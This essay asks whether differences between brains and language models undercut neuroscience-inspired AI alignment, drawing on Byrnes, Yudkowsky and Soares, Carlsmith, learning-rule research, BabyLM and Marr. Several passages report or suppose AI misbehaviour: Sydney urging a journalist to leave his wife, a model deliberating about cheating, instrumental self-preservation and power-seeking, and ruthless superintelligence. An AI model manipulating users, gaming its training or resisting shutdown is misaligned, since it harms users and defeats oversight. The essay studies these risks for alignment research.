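# Do Differences Between Brains and Deep Learning Systems Undermine Neuroscience-Inspired Alignment?

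## What does the objection say, and which uses of brain science does it target?

The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* defines AI alignment as the part of AI safety research that tries to build systems whose behaviour fits human values, intentions and goals. The standard example of failure is a system told to make as many paper clips as possible, which it does at the expense of human health and safety. Neuro-inspired alignment uses findings about brains or human psychology to understand or shape the goals of AI systems. The disanalogy objection is that brains and trained networks differ too much for findings about human motivation to apply to models. Motivation here means whatever in a system makes it pursue some outcomes over others, whether or not the system feels anything.

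### How a language model comes to behave as it does

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that might come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. In pretraining, developers run the model on a very large body of text, compare each prediction with what actually came next, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that makes the correct continuation more probable. This procedure is called gradient descent. After enough repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any document.

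Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or agent. Developers first train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning. The model answers a question or attempts a task, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a second model that predicts human ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether software passes its tests. Reward in this sense is a signal used to change the weights, and the model does not necessarily enjoy it or even come to want it.

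When somebody uses the finished model, its weights normally stay fixed, but its context changes. The context is the text the model is processing, which consists of its instructions, the conversation so far, and whatever the model has written. The model repeatedly adds a piece of text to the context and then processes the longer text. A tendency to behave in some way can therefore come from the weights, which training shaped, or from the context, which is gone once the conversation is over.

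### The case for studying people

Alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued for studying humans as evidence about alignment in a 2022 post, *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment*. They reasoned that humans are the only known general intelligences with values, so a mechanism that produces values must exist in humans, and researchers can look for it.

A 2024 post, *Neuroscience and Alignment*, goes further and treats the human brain as a working example of a value-aligned system. On this view, alignment becomes an empirical problem that needs little philosophy. The post predicts that solutions from work on corrigibility, the attempt to design an AI that accepts correction and shutdown, will be hard to build into deep learning. Findings about values in the brain should be easier to build in, it argues, because biological and artificial networks rest "upon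 the same fundamental principles". Much of the argument depends on that phrase, which is vague. In a comment, the author made the weaker claim that it would not be surprising if the brain exploited the same things that make artificial networks work. One reader doubted that anybody understands either system well enough to say.

Turner and Pope are right that people have values and that some mechanism in them produces those values. The disanalogy objection is that the existence of this mechanism in humans does not mean that a network trained on text has it, or anything like it.

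### The argument in numbered form

1. In humans, a mechanism M produces a motive X.
2. A finding about X in humans supports a prediction about a model only if the model has M, or something else that does M's work.
3. Language models have neither.
4. So findings about X in humans do not support predictions about language models.

Let X be caring about a friend. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of hypothetical AI with brain-like algorithms, describes a candidate for M in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He calls it "Sympathy Reward". The brain issues positive reward when a person thinks a friend feels pleasure, and negative reward when the person thinks the friend feels displeasure. This produces a general desire to see one's friends happy. Byrnes traces the reward to a few hypothesised cell groups in the hypothalamus, which is part of what he calls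 the steering subsystem, the mostly innate circuits that supply the brain's rewards and reflexes.

Suppose psychologists find that people keep helping a friend who can no longer repay them. By premise 2, this finding gives no reason to expect an AI assistant to keep looking after a user when nothing rewards it for doing so, unless the assistant has a Sympathy Reward or a stand-in for one. By premise 3, it has neither, because it has no hypothalamus and its training contained no signal that rose whenever someone it counted as a friend was happy.

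The four-line argument is valid, so any dispute must be about its premises, and the example shows how much depends on what M is. Byrnes proposes a dedicated circuit. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer another account in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They guess that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as templates, and that the feelings they simulated affected their own, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. Gradient descent cannot take this shortcut in the same way, because an AI does not start out with a humanlike brain to use as the template. *Against empathy-by-default* quotes and disputes a third view, that empathy results from a general learning arrangement in mammals, in which a learned model of reward links a few basic rewards to a rich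 picture of the world. If that view were right, engineers might reproduce M without meaning to, and premise 3 would be much harder to defend.

"M's work" is also ambiguous. *Niceness is unnatural* argues that there are many ways to do what kindness did for human ancestors without being kind. A creature that kept exact track of favours and shared genes could hold an alliance together without caring about anyone. So for the objection to make sense, "M's work" has to mean producing the caring, not securing the advantages that caring once brought.

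On this reading, premise 3 makes a strong claim and a doubtful one. The strong claim is that language models lack M itself, which hardly anyone disputes. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which favours bringing neuroscience and AI together, concedes that current AI models are not biologically, cognitively or developmentally plausible, though it is concerned more with abilities than with motives. The doubtful claim is that nothing else in a model serves the same function as M. Byrnes describes a relative of Sympathy Reward, "Approval Reward", which makes people want others to think well of them and take pride in following norms even when alone. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he grants that language models behave to some extent as though they had Approval Reward, because imitation of humans has shaped them so heavily. He declines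 to judge whether this behaviour would persist in more powerful models.

### A weak form and a strong form

Line 4 states the weak form of the objection, which is that we are not justified in inferring from humans to models. A model may or may not care about its user, and we cannot tell which from studies of human friendship. A critic can hold this view without proving premise 3, because it requires only that nobody has shown a model to have M or a substitute.

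The strong form of the objection, that models' motives will differ from ours, does not follow from the four lines. Getting from "this system lacks M" to "this system lacks X" requires a further premise, that nothing else is likely to produce X. Yudkowsky and Soares try to supply this premise. They trace friendship to the need for allies in a tribe, and general kindness to shortcuts that evolution took before human ancestors were clever enough to work out their alliances by explicit reasoning. They suggest that aliens who were good at arithmetic before they became social might have ended up with precise instincts about kin and no wider goodwill, and that an AI is even further from us. They compare expecting humanlike motives in an AI to expecting a robot arm to be soft and full of blood after seeing only biological arms.

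The robot arm is a good reason not to assume that a function needs the parts that serve it in animals. It is weaker evidence about language models, because pretraining comes close to having them imitate human writing, while nobody builds robot arms by having them imitate millions of biological arms.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, questions the strong form of the objection. In a December 2025 talk, he identifies the first premise of Yudkowsky and Soares's case as the claim that current techniques will produce AIs with "a complex tangle of strange alien drives", and says he is not so sure. The essay behind the talk, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), gives one reason for doubt. Natural selection could not give early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because no human had that concept until recently. A model, by contrast, learns concepts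 such as honesty and harmlessness in pretraining, very early in its development, so they are available when its motives form. Carlsmith adds that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

Carlsmith also argues that people count the evidence unevenly. In 2023 a Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney declared its love to a journalist and urged him to leave his wife, and many observers took this as a sign of an alien mind. Carlsmith argues that anyone who counts Sydney as evidence should also count how rarely chatbots have behaved that way since. He still thinks it plausible that models' motives are strange underneath, and points to transcripts in which a model, reasoning about whether to cheat, drifts into garbled refrains about "illusions". The strong form is therefore an open hypothesis with evidence on both sides, though its more confident advocates claim much more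 for it.

The strong form also depends awkwardly on the field it seems to dismiss. Anyone who predicts that models will lack kindness because they lack M must know what M is, and that takes neuroscience or psychology. The weak form doesn't require this knowledge, and ignorance about M only strengthens it. Byrnes is consistent here, because he studies the human mechanism closely and bases his forecast about future AI on its absence.

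### Three uses of brain science

The objection applies most directly to predicting models from humans, that is, expecting a trained network to acquire, keep or lose goals in the ways people are known to. Turner and Pope use some of their human evidence this way. Every line of the argument bears on such predictions, and a researcher who wants to defend one has to find M or a substitute in the model.

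Copying a brain mechanism into an AI is a different project. An engineer who wants to do this already agrees that the AI lacks the mechanism, so premise 3 is the reason for the project rather than an objection to it. Byrnes's work is the clearest case. He considers a future reinforcement learning agent with a slot in its source code for a reward function, and asks what programmers should write there. He would include versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and leave out their opposites, which make people enjoy the suffering of enemies and want to pick fights. He argues that simply rewarding good behaviour will not work. If a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules, the robot ends up wanting to be noticed following the rules, but takes no pride in following them.

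For copying, the problem is with premise 1 instead. M produces X in people, who have human bodies and grow up at human speed in a human culture. Byrnes warns that the same drives may produce different behaviour under other conditions. A sufficiently powerful agent with only Sympathy Reward could strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. A commenter on *Neuroscience and Alignment* made a similar point with a puddle, which fits its hole perfectly until someone moves it to another hole. The post's author replied that finding out which conditions preserve human values is a technical problem, perhaps a hard one, and needs no deep philosophy. That seems right, but researchers would still have to test whether a copy works in the new system, because they could not infer it from the human case.

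Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) set out the broadest programme in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap that includes proposals to train AI systems on brain data and to infer the brain's reward functions. They concede that a naive replica of the human brain would reproduce its faults and its strengths, and recommend copying selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate.

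The same roadmap also covers borrowing research methods from neuroscience, where the objection barely applies. Neuroscientists have spent decades studying complex networks of cells, and some of their techniques help researchers study artificial networks. To use these techniques, a researcher needs a system with many interacting units and a way to measure them. The inference doesn't rely on any claim about human motives. A borrowed technique may still be useless on a language model, but researchers can learn that by trying it.

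### Comfort and alarm from one argument

The same argument can reassure when X is a dangerous motive. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun apply it to the urge to survive and dominate, with natural selection as M. They argue that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them. LeCun has since repeated the point, saying in remarks reported by ThePrint that the human desire to dominate comes from being social animals, not from intelligence. Zador later co-authored the Mineault roadmap. The two positions are compatible if one expects that AI systems won't develop bad drives on their own and that people will have to build in the good ones.

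In *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy. Won't AI lack those evolved drives?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use premise 2 to answer the reassurance. A robot sent to fetch coffee will avoid being hit by a truck even though it has no survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is wrecked. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and another pioneer of the field, makes the same argument in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). In the same essay, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that an AI would care about its survival only if it had a precarious, self-maintaining body. He may be right about caring, but the robot can avoid the truck without caring about its survival.

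The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has a better reply there. She argues that a person asked to get coffee does not gather all the world's resources to make sure of delivering it, so pursuing a goal need not lead to seeking power. But her counterexample is a human, so if findings about human motives are weak evidence about AI, her example is too.

When X is kindness, the argument's conclusion is alarming. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes writes that evolution kept humans from being ruthless by giving them social instincts. He argues that a powerful reinforcement learning agent will have no such instincts unless its programmers supply them, and that nobody yet knows how. He exempts today's language models because, he says, they take most of their behaviour from people, who are mostly not ruthless. His forecast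 therefore also depends on whether something else plays M's role, and for language models the candidate is imitation. One commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of how developers train these models, which would weaken the exemption with each generation.

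## How do language models differ from brains in architecture, learning and data?

Language models differ from brains in their design, how they learn and the data they learn from. The claim that models lack M, or anything that serves the same function, often starts from these differences. But a difference supports the disanalogy objection only if it could change what a system pursues. If it affects only how fast or how well the system learns, findings about human motives may still apply.

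### Attention and recurrence

Current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that can be several thousand long. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, attention can update the vector at one position with information from the vectors at earlier positions. For example, in "the dog chased the ball until it burst", attention can add to the vector for "burst" the information that it was the ball that burst.

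To do this, the layer multiplies each vector by three matrices of learned weights, which yields three new vectors. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a file, and the value like the file's contents. ("Value" is an engineer's label here and has nothing to do with what a system values.) Stacking the vectors for all positions gives three tables, Q, K and V, and the layer computes:

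softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A high total means a good match. Longer lists tend to give larger totals, so the layer divides by √d, where d is the length of a key. Softmax then turns the scores for each query into positive weights that add up to 1. It does this by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum. If only "ball" and "dog" mattered to "burst", with scores of 2 and 0, their weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12. The layer then adds up the value vectors in those proportions, so "burst" receives mostly the contents of "ball".

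Circuits in the brain have loops. Neurons send signals back, directly or through other neurons, to the cells that drive them. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, describe the brain's language processing as recurrent in this sense, with connections that run both ways between regions. A common simplified model of a recurrent circuit is:

τ dx/dt = −x + W f(x) + u

Here x is the activity of the neurons, u is input from outside, W holds the strengths of the connections among the neurons, and f converts a neuron's activity into the signal it sends. The term −x makes activity fade over a time of roughly τ unless something sustains it, and W f(x) is the input the neurons receive from one another. The circuit's activity can keep changing without a prompt, when u is zero, and its present state retains some information about what happened earlier and how long ago.

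In The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano contrasts transformers with brains. He writes that transformers have no internal dynamics, no way to tell time and no working memory of their own. They can represent word order only because engineers tag each vector with its position, and they make up for the missing memory by lengthening the input at every step. In his example, ChatGPT could not wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it ran a piece of code. Brain tissue, by contrast, can keep time even outside the animal. A 2025 podcast from The Transmitter describes an experiment in which Buonomano and colleagues trained slices of brain tissue with pulses of light and found that populations of neurons learned to predict when the pulses would come.

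Buonomano also objects to the word "attention". Cognitive neuroscientists use it for selective processing that expectations or the will can direct, whereas the formula scores the relationship between all pairs of words. The formula is also awkward to implement with neurons, because QKᵀ multiplies activity by activity. Most operations in a neural network multiply activity by weights, which is roughly what a synapse does. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the 1940s model of the neuron behind artificial neural networks is "complete rubbish".

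Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) see a closer likeness in their survey of neuroscience and AI, where they say that transformer attention and large-scale pretraining mirror processes such as working memory and memory consolidation. That may hold for what these processes do, but Buonomano's account describes the wiring more specifically and more convincingly.

He overstates one point, though, when he writes that transformers keep no memory of their states from the previous time step. When a language model writes, each new token becomes input to the first layer, and attention at the new position reads the keys and values from every earlier position. Those keys and values are internal states, and in practice the software stores them to avoid recomputing them. Feeding tokens back in also lengthens the chain of computation. A model with 100 layers performs 100 steps in sequence to produce one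 token, but after writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning it may have performed 100,000, with later steps building on earlier ones.

This kind of recurrence is more limited than a brain's. Stored keys and values can influence only higher layers at later positions. A conclusion formed in the upper layers can reach the lower layers only as a written token, and a choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits. The software could also recompute everything in the stored states from the text and the weights.

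Language models lack continuous dynamics, which could affect how a want changes over time. A thirsty animal gets thirstier even while it does nothing, because its body keeps losing water. A language model computes nothing between requests, so no want can build up or fade during that time. An agent continues a long task because a program calls the model repeatedly with the instructions still in its context. Findings about human craving or boredom that depend on wants building up and fading should therefore apply poorly to language models, unless the models have learned to imitate the pattern.

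We can learn much less from the architecture about what a model pursues. Attention moves information from one position to another, and a model that helps its users can use the same attention formula as a model that cheats them. Two such models would differ in their weights or their instructions.

### Backpropagation and its rivals

To improve a network, a training procedure has to work out how much each of billions of weights contributed to an error. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation, the method behind nearly all deep learning, solves it by working backwards from the output. Take a small network with one hidden layer, whose activity is h = f(W₁x) for an input x, and whose output is y = W₂h. If the correct output is t, the error is e = y − t, and the procedure changes the two sets of weights as follows:

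ΔW₂ = −η e hᵀ

ΔW₁ = −η [(W₂ᵀe) ⊙ f′(W₁x)] xᵀ

Here η sets the step size, f′ measures how strongly each hidden unit responds to a small change in its input, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A synapse could plausibly follow the rule for W₂, which needs only the activity at one end of a connection and the error at the other. The rule for W₁ contains W₂ᵀ, the strengths of the next layer's connections used in reverse. Synapses send signals mostly one way, so a brain would need a second set of connections running backwards with matching strengths, which is known as the weight transport problem. *Local processors*, a review of computation in dendrites (the branches on which neurons receive input), lists this need for symmetric pathways among the reasons biologists find backpropagation implausible.

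Timing is another difficulty in explaining how a brain could use backpropagation. A computer runs the network forwards, stores each unit's activity, and then sends error signals backwards in a separate phase without changing the stored activities. A brain can't easily stop processing sights and sounds while it computes the errors it made a moment ago.

The simplest alternative uses information already present at the synapse, plus a chemical broadcast:

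Δw = η × (activity before the synapse) × (activity after it) × M

In this formula, M is the level of a neuromodulator, a chemical such as dopamine that affects large parts of the brain at once. (It is unrelated to the mechanism M of the numbered argument.) If dopamine rises after a success, synapses that were recently active get stronger. The rule needs no backward pathway, but every synapse receives the same signal, which doesn't show how much each one contributed to the result. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) argue in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* that networks cannot use global signals of this sort to learn complex computations at the scale seen in brains, and that error signals specific to each neuron work better.

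Some evidence suggests that the cortex has teaching signals specific to individual neurons. In *Local processors*, a teaching signal from higher areas arrives on one set of a neuron's dendrites and ordinary input arrives on another, and a mismatch between the two changes nearby synapses. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* reports an experiment in which recorded neural activity controlled the task, so researchers knew what each neuron contributed. The signals in the dendrites differed from cell to cell, in ways that correlated with each neuron's role and with later changes in its activity. These correlations don't establish whether the signals caused the learning. Max and colleagues propose a model of the cortex in which separate populations of "error neurons" carry out a form of backpropagation. If the cortex works like their model,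 brains and language models differ less in how they learn than critics usually suppose.

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) argues that the brain learns in a different way from backpropagation. In its example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Backpropagation would trace the error about the sound back to the sight of the river and weaken the connections in between, including some that also supported the expectation of salmon. The next time the bear saw the river, it would expect the smell of salmon less strongly, even though that expectation had been correct.

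Their alternative, prospective configuration, changes the activity first and the weights afterwards. It arises naturally in predictive coding networks, where each layer predicts the activity of the next and the network reduces a total error, or "energy":

E = ½ Σ |xₗ − Wₗ f(xₗ₋₁)|²

The term xₗ is the activity of layer l, and each term in the sum is the squared gap between that activity and the prediction from the layer before. To learn, the network holds the input and the observed outcome fixed and lets the activities in between settle until they minimize E. Each weight changes only after that, using the activity and the error at its two ends. In the bear example, the hidden activity drops to fit the silence. That drop alone would leave the salmon smell underpredicted, so the same update strengthens the connection to the smell, and the bear still expects salmon.

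In simulations by Song and colleagues, networks trained this way suffered less interference than networks trained by backpropagation. The former forgot less when training alternated between two sets of clothing images, learned more from few examples, and collected more reward in three standard reinforcement learning tasks. These results support the idea as an account of efficient learning in animals. They don't show that it would work at the scale of a language model, because the networks were much smaller and the settling phase takes a lot of computation.

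The paper also reanalyses a human experiment that is more relevant to motivation. People chose repeatedly between two options, one of which was rewarded more often, and the experimenters occasionally switched which one that was. After an unrewarded choice, a brain signal that tracks expected reward fell if the person chose the same option again and rose if the person switched. A single unrewarded choice had apparently made the other option look better, which standard reinforcement learning models do not predict. A minimal network reproduced this pattern when trained with prospective configuration but not with backpropagation. However, the researchers had built part of the solution into the network by including a hidden unit to represent which option was better.

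A learning rule can thus affect how preferences change after a single event. But a language model might behave like the human subjects without any change to its weights, because it could infer from the earlier choices in its context that the options had swapped.

*Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* points out that when learning succeeds, the brain's parameters have by definition moved in a direction that reduces error. This is true whether the brain uses backpropagation, dendritic signals or prospective configuration. That limits how much the learning rule can matter to motives, because the rule doesn't determine what counts as an error. The reward function or training objective sets that in a model, and innate drives help set it in an animal.

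The learning rule could still matter in two ways. First, many different settings of the weights can produce equally low error, and two rules might arrive at different ones, so two systems could behave alike in training but pursue different things afterwards. Second, interference could affect traits as well as skills. If developers train an assistant to stop flattering people, and its patience depends on some of the same weights, it might become less patient too. Song and colleagues tested image classifiers and small agents, so extending their results to character is a guess. The possibility is still a reason to be cautious about using the stability of a trait in people to predict how stable it will be in a model under further training.

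### A child's words and a model's text

The difference in quantity is easy to calculate. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) puts the language a child receives by about age 12 at roughly 100 million words. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, report that current models typically train on trillions. For each trillion words the ratio is:

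1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 10,000

A model trained on ten trillion words therefore gets 100,000 times as many words as a child. A child would need about 120,000 years to hear even one trillion. Developers usually count tokens, which are on average a little shorter than English words, but that difference is small compared with the gap between model and child. The comparison also leaves out the large amount of information a child gets from sight and touch.

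Since 2023, an annual competition called the BabyLM Challenge has tested how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train on at most 10 million or 100 million words, depending on the track. The most common test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and a model passes an item if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, while individual people agree with the intended answers close to 90% of the time.

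In the studies that Bazin and colleagues compare, the best model, which learned both to predict the next word and to fill in gaps, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. GPT-2, an older design that only predicts the next word, as most chatbots do, scored 75% after 100 million. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain found in *BabyLM's First Constructions* that models from the 2024 competition had learned a wide range of grammatical constructions, including some that look identical on the surface. Models can therefore learn a large part of grammar from about as many words as a child receives.

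The models do much worse on the rarer structures that linguists cite when they argue that children must be born with knowledge of grammar. GPT-2 scored 65% on a test of these structures after training on 10 million words, and it did little better than chance at forming questions. Children process sentences much as adults do by about age five, when they have heard roughly 50 million words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split. Some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, but all fell short of people on a broader test of language understanding. The paper also cites work in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation.

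Giving models text that is more like what children hear does not reliably help. Bazin and colleagues found that GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP after training on 4.3 million words of conversation with children as after 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the top English score in the 2026 competition's multilingual track was about 81% in May. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes the system that led the track when its developers submitted it. That system gained 11 points over its baseline from a larger model, a vocabulary of single characters, and training text that another language model had summarised and translated. The other model had presumably read far more than any child, so the result shows that good text can help a model but is little evidence of how children learn without such text.

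Bazin and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effect of child-directed speech. Children may simply generalise differently from language models. Or they may respond to something in their surroundings that the models cannot register, such as whether the person talking is their caretaker. The possibility about caretakers matters for motivation, because it would mean that a child's attachments help to decide what the child learns. Pretraining has nothing similar. The standard objective is the average, over all N tokens, of how badly the model predicted each one:

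L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | everything before xᵢ)

The training loss gives equal weight to a mother's warning and a line from a washing machine manual. The model learns more from whichever it predicted worse, and who is speaking doesn't otherwise affect how much it learns.

The quantity of training text seems to affect a model's abilities much more than its goals, though it can affect goals indirectly. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test the small models by putting instructions and examples in their context, but found that the models could not reliably learn from them. They cite research in which the parts of a transformer that support this skill appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A model trained on only as many words as a child encounters might therefore be unable to adopt a goal from its instructions, in which case any goal it pursued would have to come from its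 weights.

### Reading and acting

A child also acts on the world from the start, and its actions change what it experiences next. When it drops a spoon, someone picks it up or gets cross. When it points at something and asks for its name, it chooses which word it will hear next. In pretraining, a language model learns from a fixed distribution of text, and its predictions don't affect which document comes next.

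Pretraining differs from reinforcement learning in a way that could directly affect motivation. Reinforcement learning requires a learner whose actions have consequences. Ordinary pretraining does not strengthen outputs because of their consequences, so a pretrained model has never been reinforced for achieving a goal. It can still learn a great deal about people who pursue goals, and later sections discuss whether that is enough to give it human-like motives.

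Post-training supplies some of this experience, because the model's actions determine its reward and, on longer tasks, the situation it faces next. But a model already has its concepts when it starts acting on them, whereas a child forms many of its concepts while trying to get things. *NeuroAI and Beyond* contrasts the long human childhood, in which people learn about the world and absorb their culture through reinforcement and imitation, with language models that developers only adjust after pretraining. Carlsmith counts learning concepts first as a reason to expect less alien motives, but it could also make a model's motives shallower. None of the experiments described here compares the two orders.

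BabyLM came closest to a test with its 2025 interaction track, where small models could learn from a larger teacher. In the winning entry, the student continued a story, the teacher scored the continuation for coherence, readability and creativity, and the student learned from the score through reinforcement learning. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that interaction was not yet as effective as plain pretraining. They measured language skill and similarity to human readers, but not whether the students came to pursue goals. BabyLM has since merged the interaction track into its main tracks.

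### What would change if engineers swapped the parts?

Buonomano notes that the field is returning to recurrent designs such as Mamba, partly to save energy, although these are not very brain-like either. If a developer replaced the transformer in an existing assistant with a recurrent network, trained it on the same text with the same rewards, and found that it learned as well, there would be little reason to expect it to have different values. Small-scale evidence on grammar is consistent with this. In some experiments that Bazin and colleagues review, transformers and an older type of recurrent network learned from children's conversations. Both favored surface word order over sentence structure, so recurrence did not make the networks learn like children.

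Training an AI assistant with prospective configuration instead of backpropagation might change how many examples it needs and how much learning one thing interferes with what it learns about others. It might also lead the assistant to acquire different habits among those that fit the training equally well, which is worth testing experimentally. But if the developer kept the same network and learning rule and rewarded the assistant for keeping people in conversation as long as possible, almost everyone would expect its aims to change.

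Attention, backpropagation and the number of words are therefore weak grounds for the disanalogy objection, although critics can state these differences most exactly. They mainly affect efficiency, though they also affect how wants change over time and may give further training side effects. The difference between learning by reading and learning by acting is a better ground, because it concerns which behaviour ever had consequences for the learner. Developers are also reducing this difference fastest, by devoting more of training to reinforcement learning. The rewards in that training still come from developers, while many of a child's rewards come from its own body.

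## Can brains and networks be alike in what they compute, whatever they are made of?

Many cognitive scientists hold that a mind's behaviour depends on the problem it solves and the method it uses, and that two systems can share both without sharing any materials. For example, if an AI assistant could keep its aims while engineers replaced its underlying network, the network's parts may never have mattered much. The usual vocabulary for this argument comes from the neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 book *Vision*.

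### Marr's cash register

Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. The top level, which he called computational theory, covers what the device computes and why. His example was a supermarket cash register, which adds up prices because addition fits the rules people expect at a till. Someone who buys nothing should pay nothing. The total shouldn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether the customer sorts them into two piles, and a customer who returns an item for a refund should have paid nothing for it overall. These conditions define addition mathematically, so no other operation would do.

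The middle level covers representation and algorithm. A cash register might store prices as decimal numbers and add them from the right, carrying a 1 whenever a column goes over 9. The bottom level is the hardware that carries out these steps, such as wires and transistors. A child with a pencil can follow the same algorithm using different hardware. Marr also mentions that two programmers used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to build a computer that never lost at noughts and crosses.

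In its strongest form, the reply to the disanalogy objection is that two systems that solve the same problem share whatever follows from the nature of that problem. If they also run the same algorithm, they share its characteristic mistakes. A child who forgets to carry and a register with a broken carrying mechanism both make 27 + 15 come to 32. On this view, differences in material affect only speed, energy use and how the systems wear out. So if a human motive follows from a problem that people solve, or from the algorithm they use to solve it, an AI that solves the same problem in the same way should have that motive too.

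Marr used his levels of analysis to answer an early objection similar to the disanalogy objection. Critics said that brains work in parallel and computers work one step at a time, so the two must operate very differently. Marr replied that this was a difference in algorithm. He argued that programmers can rewrite any parallel program as a serial one, so the difference gave no reason to think a computer couldn't do the same tasks as a brain.

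He thought that hardware sometimes matters, however. The afterimage that people see after staring at a light bulb depends mainly on the physical mechanisms of vision. Some motives probably depend on hardware too. A smoker craves nicotine because the molecule fits receptors on certain nerve cells, and we have no reason to expect the craving in a system without those receptors, whatever algorithm it runs.

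### Octopus pain and aeroplane wings

Philosophers have a parallel argument about mental states, called multiple realisability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces it to Hilary Putnam, who in 1967 attacked the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. Humans, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, but their nervous systems differ so much that they are unlikely to share one physical state that occurs whenever they are in pain. Putnam's argument helped make functionalism popular. Functionalists define pain by its causes and effects, and count any state that has them as pain, even in a robot. Tissue damage causes pain, and pain makes a creature cry out, nurse the wound and look for relief.

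Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to sciences such as psychology and economics. He claimed that a category in one of these sciences need not match any single category in physics. An example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn shows why this matters for predicting behaviour. An American sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict the next digit. They could not find the general pattern in a list of the caller's nerve impulses, because people's brains can store the number in countless different ways. We predict what people will do from what they want and believe, and rarely need to know about their cells.

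If Putnam and Fodor are right, a network's lack of neurons does not show that it lacks motives. The disanalogy objection need not claim that it does, because its second premise allows that a model might have "something else that does M's work". An objector can accept that kindness could exist in silicon and still ask for evidence that it exists in a particular model.

Even when different materials realise the same state, only some of what we know about one case applies to the other. David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim replied to Putnam and Fodor that psychologists could identify pain with one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Temperature, similarly, is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but a different quantity in a solid, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. Heat flows from hotter things to cooler ones whatever they are made of, but the law that connects a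 gas's temperature to its pressure doesn't apply to a brick. Multiple realisability leaves open whether a finding about human motives is general, like the law of heat flow, or local, like the gas law. Loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, might be found in anything that weighs outcomes, or only in animals like us.

Some philosophers now doubt that multiple realisation is as common as Putnam assumed. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, describes an experiment in which researchers rerouted ferrets' optic nerves to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, but much worse than normal ferrets, and their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. If doing the same job usually requires a similar structure, a model with a substitute for M should contain a recognisable counterpart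 to M's organisation. Researchers could look for one, and a thorough search that failed would be evidence for the objection.

People also disagree about which level of description determines whether a system has a mental state. For consciousness, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) extends Marr's three levels to five, from outward behaviour to the relation between an organism and its environment. In the paper's illustrative calculations, the probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending as much on which level the assessor considers decisive as on how they read the evidence. Motivation, as used here, need not be felt, but it raises a similar problem. A language model has many motives if motives are defined by behaviour, but none if they require having a body to maintain.

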